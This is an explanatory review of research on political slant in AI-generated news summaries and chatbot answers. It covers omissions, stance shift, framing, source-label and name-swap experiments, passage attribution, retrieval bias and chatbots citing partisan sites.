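Suppose the model corrects its summary of the Reyes article by deleting "embattled" and the sentence taken from Dunn. Every remaining claim is true and the support rate is 100%. A reader will still conclude that Reyes neglects the job, because the summary mentions the absences without explaining them.

The order of the facts can have a similar effect. Xia and colleagues describe an article that began by reporting that firefighters had a fire under control and then explained how it started. The browsers' summaries began with the fire breaking out. The facts were the same, but GPT-5.2, which scored the emotions in each text, rated the summaries higher for fear.

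A checker can find omissions by reversing the procedure, splitting the article into claims and looking for each one in the summary. The corrected summary of the Reyes article keeps the damaging fact about the votes but omits the fact that mostly explains it. Every summary leaves things out, so deciding which omissions matter still takes judgement. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists for LLM judges, describes a checklist revision that added an item on misleading omissions because none of the original items caught them.

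Cunningham and colleagues measured omissions on a larger scale, using 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament. Five models summarised the debates, and another model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. Four of the five models neglected people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Claude's summaries also conveyed more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. This difference came mainly from leaving content out rather than misstating it, so checking the claims in the summaries would have missed most of the gap.

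Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the results reduced the effect of speaking order but not the gap between parties. That gap does not necessarily reflect a political preference, because the parties' speeches may differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to summarise.

### Stance shift

Stance shift measures how much more or less favourable a summary is than its source:

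Δ = *v*(summary) − *v*(source)

Both favourability scores must be for the same politician and on the same scale. If readers score the Reyes article at −0.2 and the corrected summary at −0.6, the shift is −0.4. A shift of zero doesn't guarantee that the summary is faithful, because a false compliment and a false accusation can cancel out.

Large shifts can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model makes every summary neutral, so that articles scoring 0.5 and −0.5 both get summaries scoring 0. The shifts are −0.5 and 0.5, which average to zero. Studies should therefore report shifts separately for favourable and unfavourable sources.

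Earlier research found large shifts in political leaning. According to *P^3SUM* (2023), summaries from six older systems differed in leaning from their articles more than half the time, and around 25% drifted to partisan extremes. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) examined summaries of 20,344 articles on issues such as abortion and gun control, and found that several models' summaries leaned liberal when the researchers did not ask for any political perspective. More recent studies have mostly found drift towards the centre, although they measure different things.

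### Framing in one-sentence summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from GPT-2-era models to GPT-4. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by using evaluative words, assigning blame or emphasising some facts over others. In summarising one article, a person wrote that a study had found shops in South Africa selling donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a system wrote of "a growing scandal".

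Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases, and agreed with the models' majority vote with a kappa of 0.616. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models called framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results. If the models call a share *q* of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

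FR = 0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*)

In political news, human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all of the most capable systems had higher rates. Systems given extra training on the human-written summaries framed less often than the same systems without it.

The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on every system's output, which may be wrong. It also keeps every rate between 16.3% and 77.8%, regardless of what the summaries contain. Length may matter too, because a longer text has more room for interpretation. The framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83.

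For political figures, the main limitation is that the framed label doesn't record the direction of the framing, so a summary that excuses Reyes and one that condemns him both count as framed. Pastorino and Moosavi also compared the systems with human summarisers, not with the framing of the articles, so a summary that faithfully kept an article's interpretation would count as framed. The results show that capable models often interpret the news in a single sentence, but not that they shift its stance.

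### Summaries that drift to the centre

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, compared summaries with their sources. They took 1,000 articles that the media-rating company AllSides had labelled left, centre or right, in equal numbers. Nine models summarised each article four times, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary.

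The faithful summaries matched the article's label only about 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most mismatched summaries were labelled centre, and the models rarely produced the opposite of the requested slant. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse and suggest that cautious safety training may cause it, though they did not test this.

Much of the apparent drift could come from the judge. In another part of the study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled full articles from the same collection, and its agreement with AllSides had a kappa of only 0.205. With three equally common labels, that corresponds to agreement on about 47% of the articles (1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3). So if a model had copied each article in full, Gemini would have given the "summary" the expected label less than half the time. The faithful summaries received the expected label only slightly less often than that.

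Gemini could recognise obvious slant, labelling 95% of Grok 4's deliberately left-leaning summaries as left and 83% of its deliberately right-leaning ones as right. But it often labelled mildly slanted text as centrist, so the study provides only weak evidence that the models moved faithful summaries towards the centre. The study gives better evidence about deliberate slant, where the models differed widely. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, produced a recognisably right-leaning summary in only 32% of its attempts.

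### News summaries in AI browsers

Xia and colleagues tested the summaries that ordinary users would get. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026 they opened every article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and summarised it with each browser's built-in summary feature. GPT-5.2 rated each article and summary as negative, neutral or positive towards each party, including its politicians and policies.

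| Article's stance | Articles | Summaries with a more neutral stance |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Unfavourable to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Unfavourable to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

The summaries were less partisan than the articles in all four groups, and more than 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries. However, the browsers toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. For Democrats, they toned down both almost equally often.

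To find out why, the researchers read 20 of the articles and their summaries. Praise often depended on positive wording or one-sided quotations, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tended to be the substance of the story. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side issue in an article that praised Republicans, so a summariser could drop it. This could explain part of the pattern, but 20 articles are too few to show how much.

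The articles cannot explain the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same ones. Edge tempered the praise in 53% of the articles favourable to Republicans, Chrome in 40% and Comet in 31%. Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may treat praise of Republicans differently.

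Edge reduced the ideological slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Checking whether the articles supported what it wrote would not have shown this difference, because its support rate was nearly the same for left-leaning outlets (88.5%) and right-leaning ones (88.0%).

Despite the unequal percentages, the summaries were on average slightly more favourable to both parties than the articles were. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average stance shift across the three browsers, calculated from the published counts, was about +0.04 for Republicans and +0.03 for Democrats. The sample contained five times as many unfavourable articles about Republicans as favourable ones, so the browsers removed more criticism than praise even though they tempered a smaller share of the criticism. An outlet that praises Republicans could still fairly complain that the browsers weakened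 its articles.

Labelling errors may account for some of the tempering. GPT-5.2 labelled 8,739 articles neutral. Wrongly labelling just 2% of that many neutral articles as favourable to Republicans would add about 175 articles to the favourable group, a fifth of its actual size. Accurate summaries of those articles would be neutral, and the study would count them as tempered. The same number of errors would matter much less in the larger unfavourable group. But such errors cannot explain why the browsers differed on the same articles.

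In some tasks, models drift towards stronger positions rather than towards neutrality. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, told a model to argue for one of five positions on a proposition, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and then had the same model identify the position from the argument alone. None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time in the default setup. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "agree" in only 14.7%, mainly because moderate positions came out as strong ones. These models were given only a one-line position, whereas a news article contains details and qualifications that a summary can preserve.

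### Fidelity and neutrality as separate goals

Xia and colleagues count a summary that is more neutral than its article as an improvement because it reduces bias. By the standard of fidelity, however, the added neutrality is an error, so a developer cannot use a low bias score as evidence that a summariser is faithful.

One argument for neutral summaries is that research has linked partisan news to hostility between parties. Negative coverage also discourages many people from following the news. A reader who opens an article from a search result may not know the outlet's politics and may want only the facts. Xia and colleagues measured the texts but not their effects on readers, so it remains unclear whether tempered summaries reduce hostility.

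The argument for preserving an author's emphasis is that it is part of what the article communicates. Emphasis can show that a problem is urgent, that someone is to blame, or that the author is biased. If an editorial demands that Reyes resign, a summary that says it "discusses the senator's attendance" leaves out its main point and makes a partisan outlet look more measured than it is. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a summarisation method designed to preserve an article's moral framing.

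Attribution can often reconcile the two goals, as with Renwick and Holt. "The editorial calls on Reyes to resign and accuses him of abandoning his voters" preserves the editorial's position without endorsing it.

### How far to trust automatic framing scores

Automatic scoring can be misleading when a summary attributes views to its source. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that the author only quoted or described when it rated ideological bias. Under that rule, the sentence about the editorial counts as neutral, so the study would record a reduction in bias even though the summary was faithful. Some of the reported reduction in ideological bias may therefore come from phrases like "the author argues". The instructions for rating stance towards the parties had no such exception.

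Automatic scorers can also miss slant that a person would notice. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used a language model to extract the sentiment of political news without checking the results against human labels. It acknowledges that this leaves out sentiment a person would see and probably understates the role of implicit cues. A summary that slants a story by omission would be especially easy to miss, because its wording need not be negative. The scorer should at least have the article as well as the summary.

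The human checks in these studies are encouraging but small. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2 matched one annotator's rating of stance towards Republicans in 82% of cases and towards Democrats in 92%. It makes too many errors to be relied on for judging a single summary of an article about Reyes. As with other LLM judges, its scores are more useful for comparing several systems on the same large set of articles, and someone should still read a sample of the summaries on which the systems differ.

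## Changing the name, the passage or the source label to find what caused the slant

A stance shift shows that a summary is more or less favourable to a politician than its article, but not why. The politician's name may have led the model to draw on what it learned in training, or the model may have given one hostile passage too much weight. An investigator can separate these causes by changing one part of the supplied text, repeating the request and comparing the scores.

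### A two-by-two test

In an invented example, a newspaper article discusses Judith Crane, a senator famous enough for the model to have background knowledge of her. In one paragraph, a former aide criticises her. The investigator makes four versions of the article, using either Crane's name or "the senator", each with and without the aide's paragraph. The model summarises every version many times, and readers score the summaries from −2 (very unfavourable) to +2 (very favourable).

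| | Critical passage present | Critical passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name present | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Name masked | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The name effect is the score with Crane's name minus the score without it. It is −0.8 − (−0.3) = −0.5 with the critical passage present and −0.5 − 0.0 = −0.5 with the passage removed. The passage effect, calculated the same way, is −0.8 − (−0.5) = −0.3 with Crane's name and −0.3 − 0.0 = −0.3 without it. The two effects add up to the original article's score of −0.8. The name lowered the score more than the critical passage did.

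They add up only because neither effect depends on the other. Suppose the summaries with Crane's name but without the criticism had scored −0.1 instead of −0.5. The name would then lower the score by 0.5 when the article contains the criticism but by only 0.1 when it does not. Likewise, the criticism would cost Crane 0.7 and an unnamed senator 0.3. The difference is called an interaction:

(−0.8 − (−0.3)) − (−0.1 − 0.0) = −0.4

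The model might, for instance, attribute the charge to the aide only when the senator is unnamed. No single number would then describe the effect of the name, and a test that used only the critical article would exaggerate how harshly the model treats Crane in general.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a single effect. If the scores of individual summaries have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 summaries has a standard error of 0.05. The name effect is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is about 0.07. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is 0.10.

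Researchers may be unable to separate the causes if they leave out some of the versions. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4, measured the combined effect of a source header and the loaded text beneath it. The researchers did not test an authoritative header above neutral text, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from the header alone.

### Replacing the name

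*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) was the first study to use name replacement on political summaries. Zhou and Tan collected 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each name with the other, and also with Barack Obama's and George W. Bush's. They then ran the original and altered articles through four summarisers older than today's chatbots. One of them, PreSumm, copies sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet write new ones.

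The three systems that write new sentences mentioned Trump by name less often than the other presidents in the same articles. They also tended to use "administration" less with Trump's name, which Zhou and Tan interpret as a more individualistic picture of his presidency. Most of the systems associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The three systems had received extra training on news from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that period. A name can therefore bring in outdated background knowledge.

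The summaries changed most when an article focused on the politician. For example, replacing Trump with Biden tended to change summaries of articles about impeachment a lot, but summaries of articles about the coronavirus or the police much less.

Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries were "anti-Trump" or "anti-conservative". They counted names and titles and did not score favourability, so their measurements would not support it. Leaving a politician's name out of a story about a scandal, for example, could help that politician. Zhou and Tan also mainly report how statistically certain the differences were, and with so many articles even a tiny difference can be nearly certain.

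Later studies tried the method on newer models, but usually asked them to classify sentences rather than write summaries. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative towards the politician. One example is "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which should get the same label whoever X is.

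The researchers measured inconsistency with entropy. If a model gives label *k* to a share *pₖ* of the names in a sentence, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*

which is zero when every name gets the same label. Every model was inconsistent in all six languages tested. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. The larger models showed stronger differences.

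A much larger audit followed in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026). It covered 984 politicians and 16 models from the Llama, Qwen, Aya and Mistral families. The tasks for politicians were about sentiment, leadership, policy intent and misconduct. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences whose wording determined the correct label. For example, a sentence saying that financial disclosures reveal X's undisclosed business ties describes a conflict of interest whoever X is.

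For each sentence and name, the researchers calculated a score *s* from the probabilities the model gave to the favourable and unfavourable labels. They then compared it with the scores for all the other names in the same sentence:

δ = (*s* − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average score over all the names and σ is the standard deviation. The models again favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. The invented sentences also seem to be a fair substitute for real text, since Llama 3 70B's results on the two kinds of text correlated at between 0.88 and 0.98.

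δ averages zero over all the names in a sentence, so higher scores for some politicians require lower scores for others. This means δ cannot show whether a model favours the left or penalises the right. Dividing by σ also gives a sentence in which names hardly matter as much weight as one in which they matter greatly. The audit is therefore good evidence about the direction of the name effect, but the size of its scores cannot be compared with Crane's −0.5.

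The audit also found that post-training reduced the differences between politicians. Rozado had found a milder political tilt in base models than in chatbots, so post-training may affect classification and open-ended writing differently.

### Removing passages

To find which passage caused a claim, an investigator could delete the sentences of an article one at a time. This is slow for a long article, and it fails when two passages contain the same accusation. *ContextCite* deletes random groups of sentences instead, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying in any one version. For each shortened article, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would write the claim in question, then fits the equation

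log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w_d v_d*

Here *d* is the number of sentences in the article, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it is deleted. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score, and *b* is a constant. A claim usually depends on only a few sentences, so the weights are fitted with LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero. The method therefore needs few random deletions. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 were enough.

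The researchers tested the method on news summaries and answers to questions written by two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the model's original text more than removing sentences chosen by other methods, such as similarity in meaning. To measure how a passage affects favourability, an investigator could generate a new summary from each shortened article and put that summary's favourability score on the left side of the equation.

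Repetition is still a problem, because the equation adds up the effects of separate sentences. Suppose that either of two passages is enough to raise the log-odds of "evasive" from 0 to 4. When the first passage is kept, the log-odds are always 4. When it is removed, they average 2, because the second passage remains half the time. The fitted weight of each passage is therefore about 2, which is better than the zero that both would get from deleting one at a time. But several articles about the same scandal could easily repeat the accusation. If five passages contain it, each one makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of 16 versions. Its weight falls to 0.25, and LASSO may reduce that to zero.

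Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. In an article about two candidates, a similar deletion could make an accusation against one seem to be about the other.

Another difficulty is that a claim may depend on something the model has already written. If a summary gives a man's year of birth and then his age, the age may appear to have no source in the article because the model calculated it from the year it had already written. Similarly, if a summary reports Crane's missed votes and then calls her unreliable, the method might trace the missed votes to the article but not the word "unreliable".

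Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, replace words with underscores instead of deleting them, so the model can tell that something is missing. In one test, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. For headlines that usually led to right-leaning stories, they looked for the smallest set of words that, when hidden, would bring the right-leaning share below half. Hiding a single word was usually enough.

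However, each share came from only ten stories, so some of these explanations are probably due to chance. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and none of its words makes a difference. Ten new stories will still include four or fewer right-leaning ones about 17% of the time. Testing each word of a twelve-word headline would then produce about two false explanations on average. An investigator should retest any word the search identifies with a larger number of new stories.

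### Changing the source label

An investigator can also keep the text the same and change its stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 statements each on every one of 24 controversial topics. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

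When the statements had no source label, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. High agreement is somewhat expected, because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written. The averages also include some disagreement, as on Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements averaged only 56%.

All four models gave lower agreement scores when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's scores fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's fell by 14 points, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6. In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was a person from China. The explanation in its output was that a Chinese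 person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

That explanation suggests the model was reacting to a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion. The results for the war in Gaza are also evidence against a uniform bias, because DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese person than with unattributed ones. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends checking for bias by asking the same question with and without the source.

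Party labels have a similar effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment in which ten people had coded 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. A typical statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Two GPT models and two Llama models coded each statement's attitude to immigration as positive, negative or neutral, both without a party label and with the label of each of four parties.

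The Green label made a positive code 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the Social Democrats' label made it 6.7 points more likely. The label of the far-right Freedom Party made a positive code 15.9 points less likely and a negative one 17.2 points more likely. The label of the centre-right People's Party also made the codes more negative, but by less. The models reacted to more parties than the human coders, who had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

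It is harder to say whether the models reacted more strongly than people. A second calculation, which matches the one for the human coders, puts the effect of the Green label at 45.6 points for the models and 22 for the people. But the first calculation put the models' effect at 13.9 points, less than a third as large, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a different task, where source labels such as "Human" and "Human+AI" swayed people's judgements of faulty reasoning more than models'.

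*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) found, with more recent models, that label effects can also depend on the text. Loi gave GPT-6 Sol two arguments about US policy on AI, each under the name of either the anti-war group CODEPINK or the College Republicans. The model rated each argument's strength from 0 to 1.

| | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 |
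| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The College Republicans led by 0.280 on national security and trailed by 0.021 on civil rights, an interaction of −0.301. If the model had preferred them in general, their advantage would have been similar on both arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol also showed interactions larger than 0.05 on German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o stayed below that level on every pair. Loi did not include a version without a source, so the results cannot show whether CODEPINK's name weakened the national-security argument or the College Republicans' name strengthened it.

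### When a name is relevant information

The main objection to these tests is that a name also gives the model accurate information. The name effect of −0.5 for Crane measures how far the named version differs from the masked one, but the masked version is not necessarily more accurate. Crane may have a poor record that the article leaves out. In the Austrian experiment, a "modern and objective" immigration policy probably means something different in a Green manifesto than in a Freedom Party one, so a well-informed human coder would use the label too.

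Loi defends some attention to sources for a similar reason. When an organisation argues against its usual position, a reader may have more reason to take the argument seriously. In an earlier audit by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the source was Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. But in another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position seemed out of character. The model gave no rule for when a surprising position should raise a rating and when it should lower it. Loi recommends judging the credibility of the source separately from the strength of the argument.

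As with Renwick's conviction, whether a description should include background knowledge depends on the request. If changing the name changes the description, that could be an error in a summary but justified in a profile.

The supplied text may also contradict the model's background knowledge, as when the older summarisers called Biden vice president in 2021. An investigator can then test which one the model relied on. When the two agree, deleting the passage may change nothing, because the model can supply the fact from memory. The investigator can instead alter a documented fact in the passage, such as how a real senator voted on a bill, and check which version appears in the summary. The summary is better evidence than the model's own account of what it used, which could be wrong.

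The result may depend on how authoritative the supplied text sounds. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) adds notes that support a wrong answer, ranging from "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y" to "According to the verified source, it is X." The weaker notes include the correct answer but the strongest does not, so a difference in their effects could come from that omission as well as from the source's authority.

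A second objection is that swapping names can produce implausible stories. If Trump replaces Biden in an article about Biden's infrastructure bill, the model may react to the contradiction rather than to Trump. Elbouanani and colleagues (2025) excluded sentences with phrases like "US President Donald Trump", which would be false with most other names.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the size of this problem. The researchers took 1,075 posts by Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal, the leaders of Spain's three main parties, and removed the names of the leaders and parties. The model gpt-oss-20b, playing people with different values, rated each post from −1 (reject) to 1 (support). It saw each post with no author and also under each of the three leaders' names.

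Support fell by 0.07 to 0.09 compared with the version without an author when the true author was named, and by 0.15 to 0.23 when the named author was implausible, such as a leader who would have been attacking their own government. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different posts, but it suggests that implausible swaps can make a name effect look much larger than it is.

### Controls

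Masking the name avoids false stories, but naming anyone at all may change the response. In the Spanish experiment, Sánchez's and Feijóo's names each lowered support by 0.100 on average, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.191. If the researchers had tested only Abascal's name, they might have attributed the whole 0.191 to the model's view of him, even though the other two names each produced about half that drop.

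A masked text may also still identify its subject. When no names were shown, the model gave Abascal's posts an average score of −0.35, compared with 0.47 for Sánchez's and 0.28 for Feijóo's. The content of the posts therefore mattered much more than the name above them, although the model may have recognised some of the authors from their positions.

Comparing several politicians helps to separate a model's reaction to one politician from its reaction to a party. Replacing Crane with Tom Reyes, from the other party, changes the senator's sex, fame and record as well as the party. An investigator could instead use several senators from each party, matched as closely as possible on those traits. If the model describes Crane more harshly than her party colleagues, her party alone cannot explain the difference. If it describes all her colleagues more harshly than the matching senators from the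 other party, party is a more likely cause.

Invented names remove most political associations. In the 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues gave each politician a fictional counterpart of the same gender, age and country, and most of the differences between left and right disappeared. The models still rated women's names slightly higher than men's (0.03 against −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower. An investigator should therefore use several invented names and match them to the real politician's background.

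An investigator can test how much of a name effect comes from a politician's record by attaching that record to an invented name. Suppose the summaries score −0.8 for Crane, −0.3 for the masked version, and −0.7 for a fictional senator whose neutral biography lists what Crane has done. The biography can then account for 0.4 of the 0.5-point name effect. The remaining 0.1 could come from the tone of Crane's press coverage in the training data, or from facts missing from the biography.

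The investigator could then change only the fictional senator's party. If the score rises from −0.7 to −0.4, the model describes the same record more leniently for one party than for the other, and accurate knowledge of Crane cannot justify that difference.

This control works only if the model does not recognise Crane from the biography, so the investigator may need to change identifying details such as her state. Checking that the invented name is unfamiliar to the model also helps. Before their main experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b about the three Spanish leaders and two invented politicians. The model identified all three leaders' parties every time and never claimed to recognise the invented names.

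## When the model finds its own sources

Swapping names and deleting passages works when an investigator chooses the articles. A chatbot with web search chooses its own articles, so the model can influence the supplied text before it writes the answer.

### From question to citation

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a user asks, "What should I know about Senator Tom Reyes?" The model decides whether to search and, if so, writes one or more queries. A retriever, the program that matches queries to pages, ranks the pages in its index. The model then reads some of the top results, selects what seems useful and condenses it into an answer. Finally, the chatbot attaches links to some sentences.

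Slant can enter at any of these steps. The query "Tom Reyes missed votes" will bring up more pages critical of him than "Tom Reyes Senate record", although the user specified neither query. The retriever may rank a campaign group's site above a newspaper because its wording is closer to the query. The model may open five pages and take most of its facts from the two harshest. A link in the answer may show a website's name but not the political group that runs it.

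A support check would miss such a slant if every sentence matched its page. In the notation for favourability, the supplied text *S* now depends partly on the model *m*, the instructions *p* and the cues about the reader *u*. To hold *S* fixed, an investigator has to do the search instead of the model.

### Whether retrievers match the politics of a query

Most new retrievers are "dense", meaning they turn each query and document into a long list of numbers and rank the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested five dense retrievers and BM25, an older method that matches words. The retrievers searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning outlets on each story.

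GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Both queries in a pair concerned the same article and the same aspect of it. In one pair about a minimum wage of $10.10, the left-leaning query asked whether the increase was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. If *R* and *L* are the numbers of right- and left-leaning articles among the top *k* results, then

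lean = (*R* − *L*)/*k*

With ten articles per query (*k* = 10), every retriever returned articles that leaned further right for the right-leaning queries. The average gap within a pair of queries was between 0.023 and 0.045, on a scale from −2 to 2. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the average lean of the ten articles by 0.2. The largest gap is therefore equivalent to one such replacement per four or five pairs, and the smallest to one per nine or so.

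Left- and right-leaning people use different words, but the gaps mostly remained when Tang and colleagues controlled for each query's partisan vocabulary. The largest change was for OpenAI's retriever, whose gap fell from 0.045 to 0.029. The retrievers were therefore probably responding to something beyond individual words, such as what a question takes for granted.

The team also used about 2,500 real questions from two Reddit forums, and the dense retrievers' gaps on these questions were between 0.024 and 0.062. Liberals and conservatives asked about different subjects on these forums, and after the same adjustment, the gap was no longer statistically significant for two of the retrievers.

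An effect this small would rarely change any one answer about Reyes. It might matter more across millions of searches, but Tang and colleagues measured only which articles came up, not how a chatbot would have used them. In a chatbot, the model also rewrites the user's question as a search query, and in doing so it could remove the user's slant or add its own.

### How far answers follow the pages

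The pages a model reads can have a much larger effect. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used 210 questions on 42 contested topics. Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question using only the top five documents from a retriever. GPT-5 mini scored each answer as supporting the proposition (1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1).

The researchers added documents that argued for only one side. When these made up an average of 19% of the documents debating each topic, the average score was 0.37 if they supported the proposition and −0.33 if they opposed it. A score of 0.37 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. Even when the share was 6%, the scores were 0.12 and −0.13.

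Two people checked the claims in 252 of the 588 added documents and found that the sources supported them. A fact-checker would therefore have found little wrong with the answers.

Yang and colleagues then tried two remedies at the 19% level. Giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one brought the scores to 0.15 and 0.04. Warning the model that its documents might be unbalanced helped much less on its own, leaving scores of 0.26 and −0.29. With both remedies, the scores were about 0.02.

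Models also differed when they had the same documents. With the opposing documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged −0.42 and Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged only −0.10. With the supporting documents, their scores were close, at 0.37 for DeepSeek and 0.32 for Gemma, so caution alone does not explain Gemma's result with the opposing ones. Some of the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps because Gemma leans towards supporting these propositions.

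The instruction to use only the retrieved documents probably made the answers follow them more closely than an ordinary chatbot's would. The questions were also about issues rather than people. A model has plenty of background knowledge about a famous senator, which can counter or reinforce what it finds.

### Partisan sites in election answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked which sources chatbots cite. Two of its analysts published the audit in Politico on 25 September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main figures. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that those sites had covered.

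Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites. ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%), followed by Copilot and Perplexity (both 54.2%), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's figure by about four points, and small differences in the ranking mean little.

About 81 answers cited a partisan site, but only one mentioned that the site was partisan. Readers often can't tell from a site's name. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the example of two sites covering Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media runs *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, runs *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local paper, has no connection to either.

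Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that this may be due more to how often the sites publish than to bias in the chatbots, since the left-leaning sites posted far more. A politically neutral retriever would return more pages from the side that published more, so the answers could favour that side without any lean in the model.

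The audit does not show how often chatbots generally cite such sites, because the analysts asked about subjects the sites had already covered. It also does not show that the answers adopted the sites' slant. It counted citations, and a chatbot could use a partisan site only for a candidate's age. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. According to Novaknown, the company sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and Politico did not independently replicate the audit.

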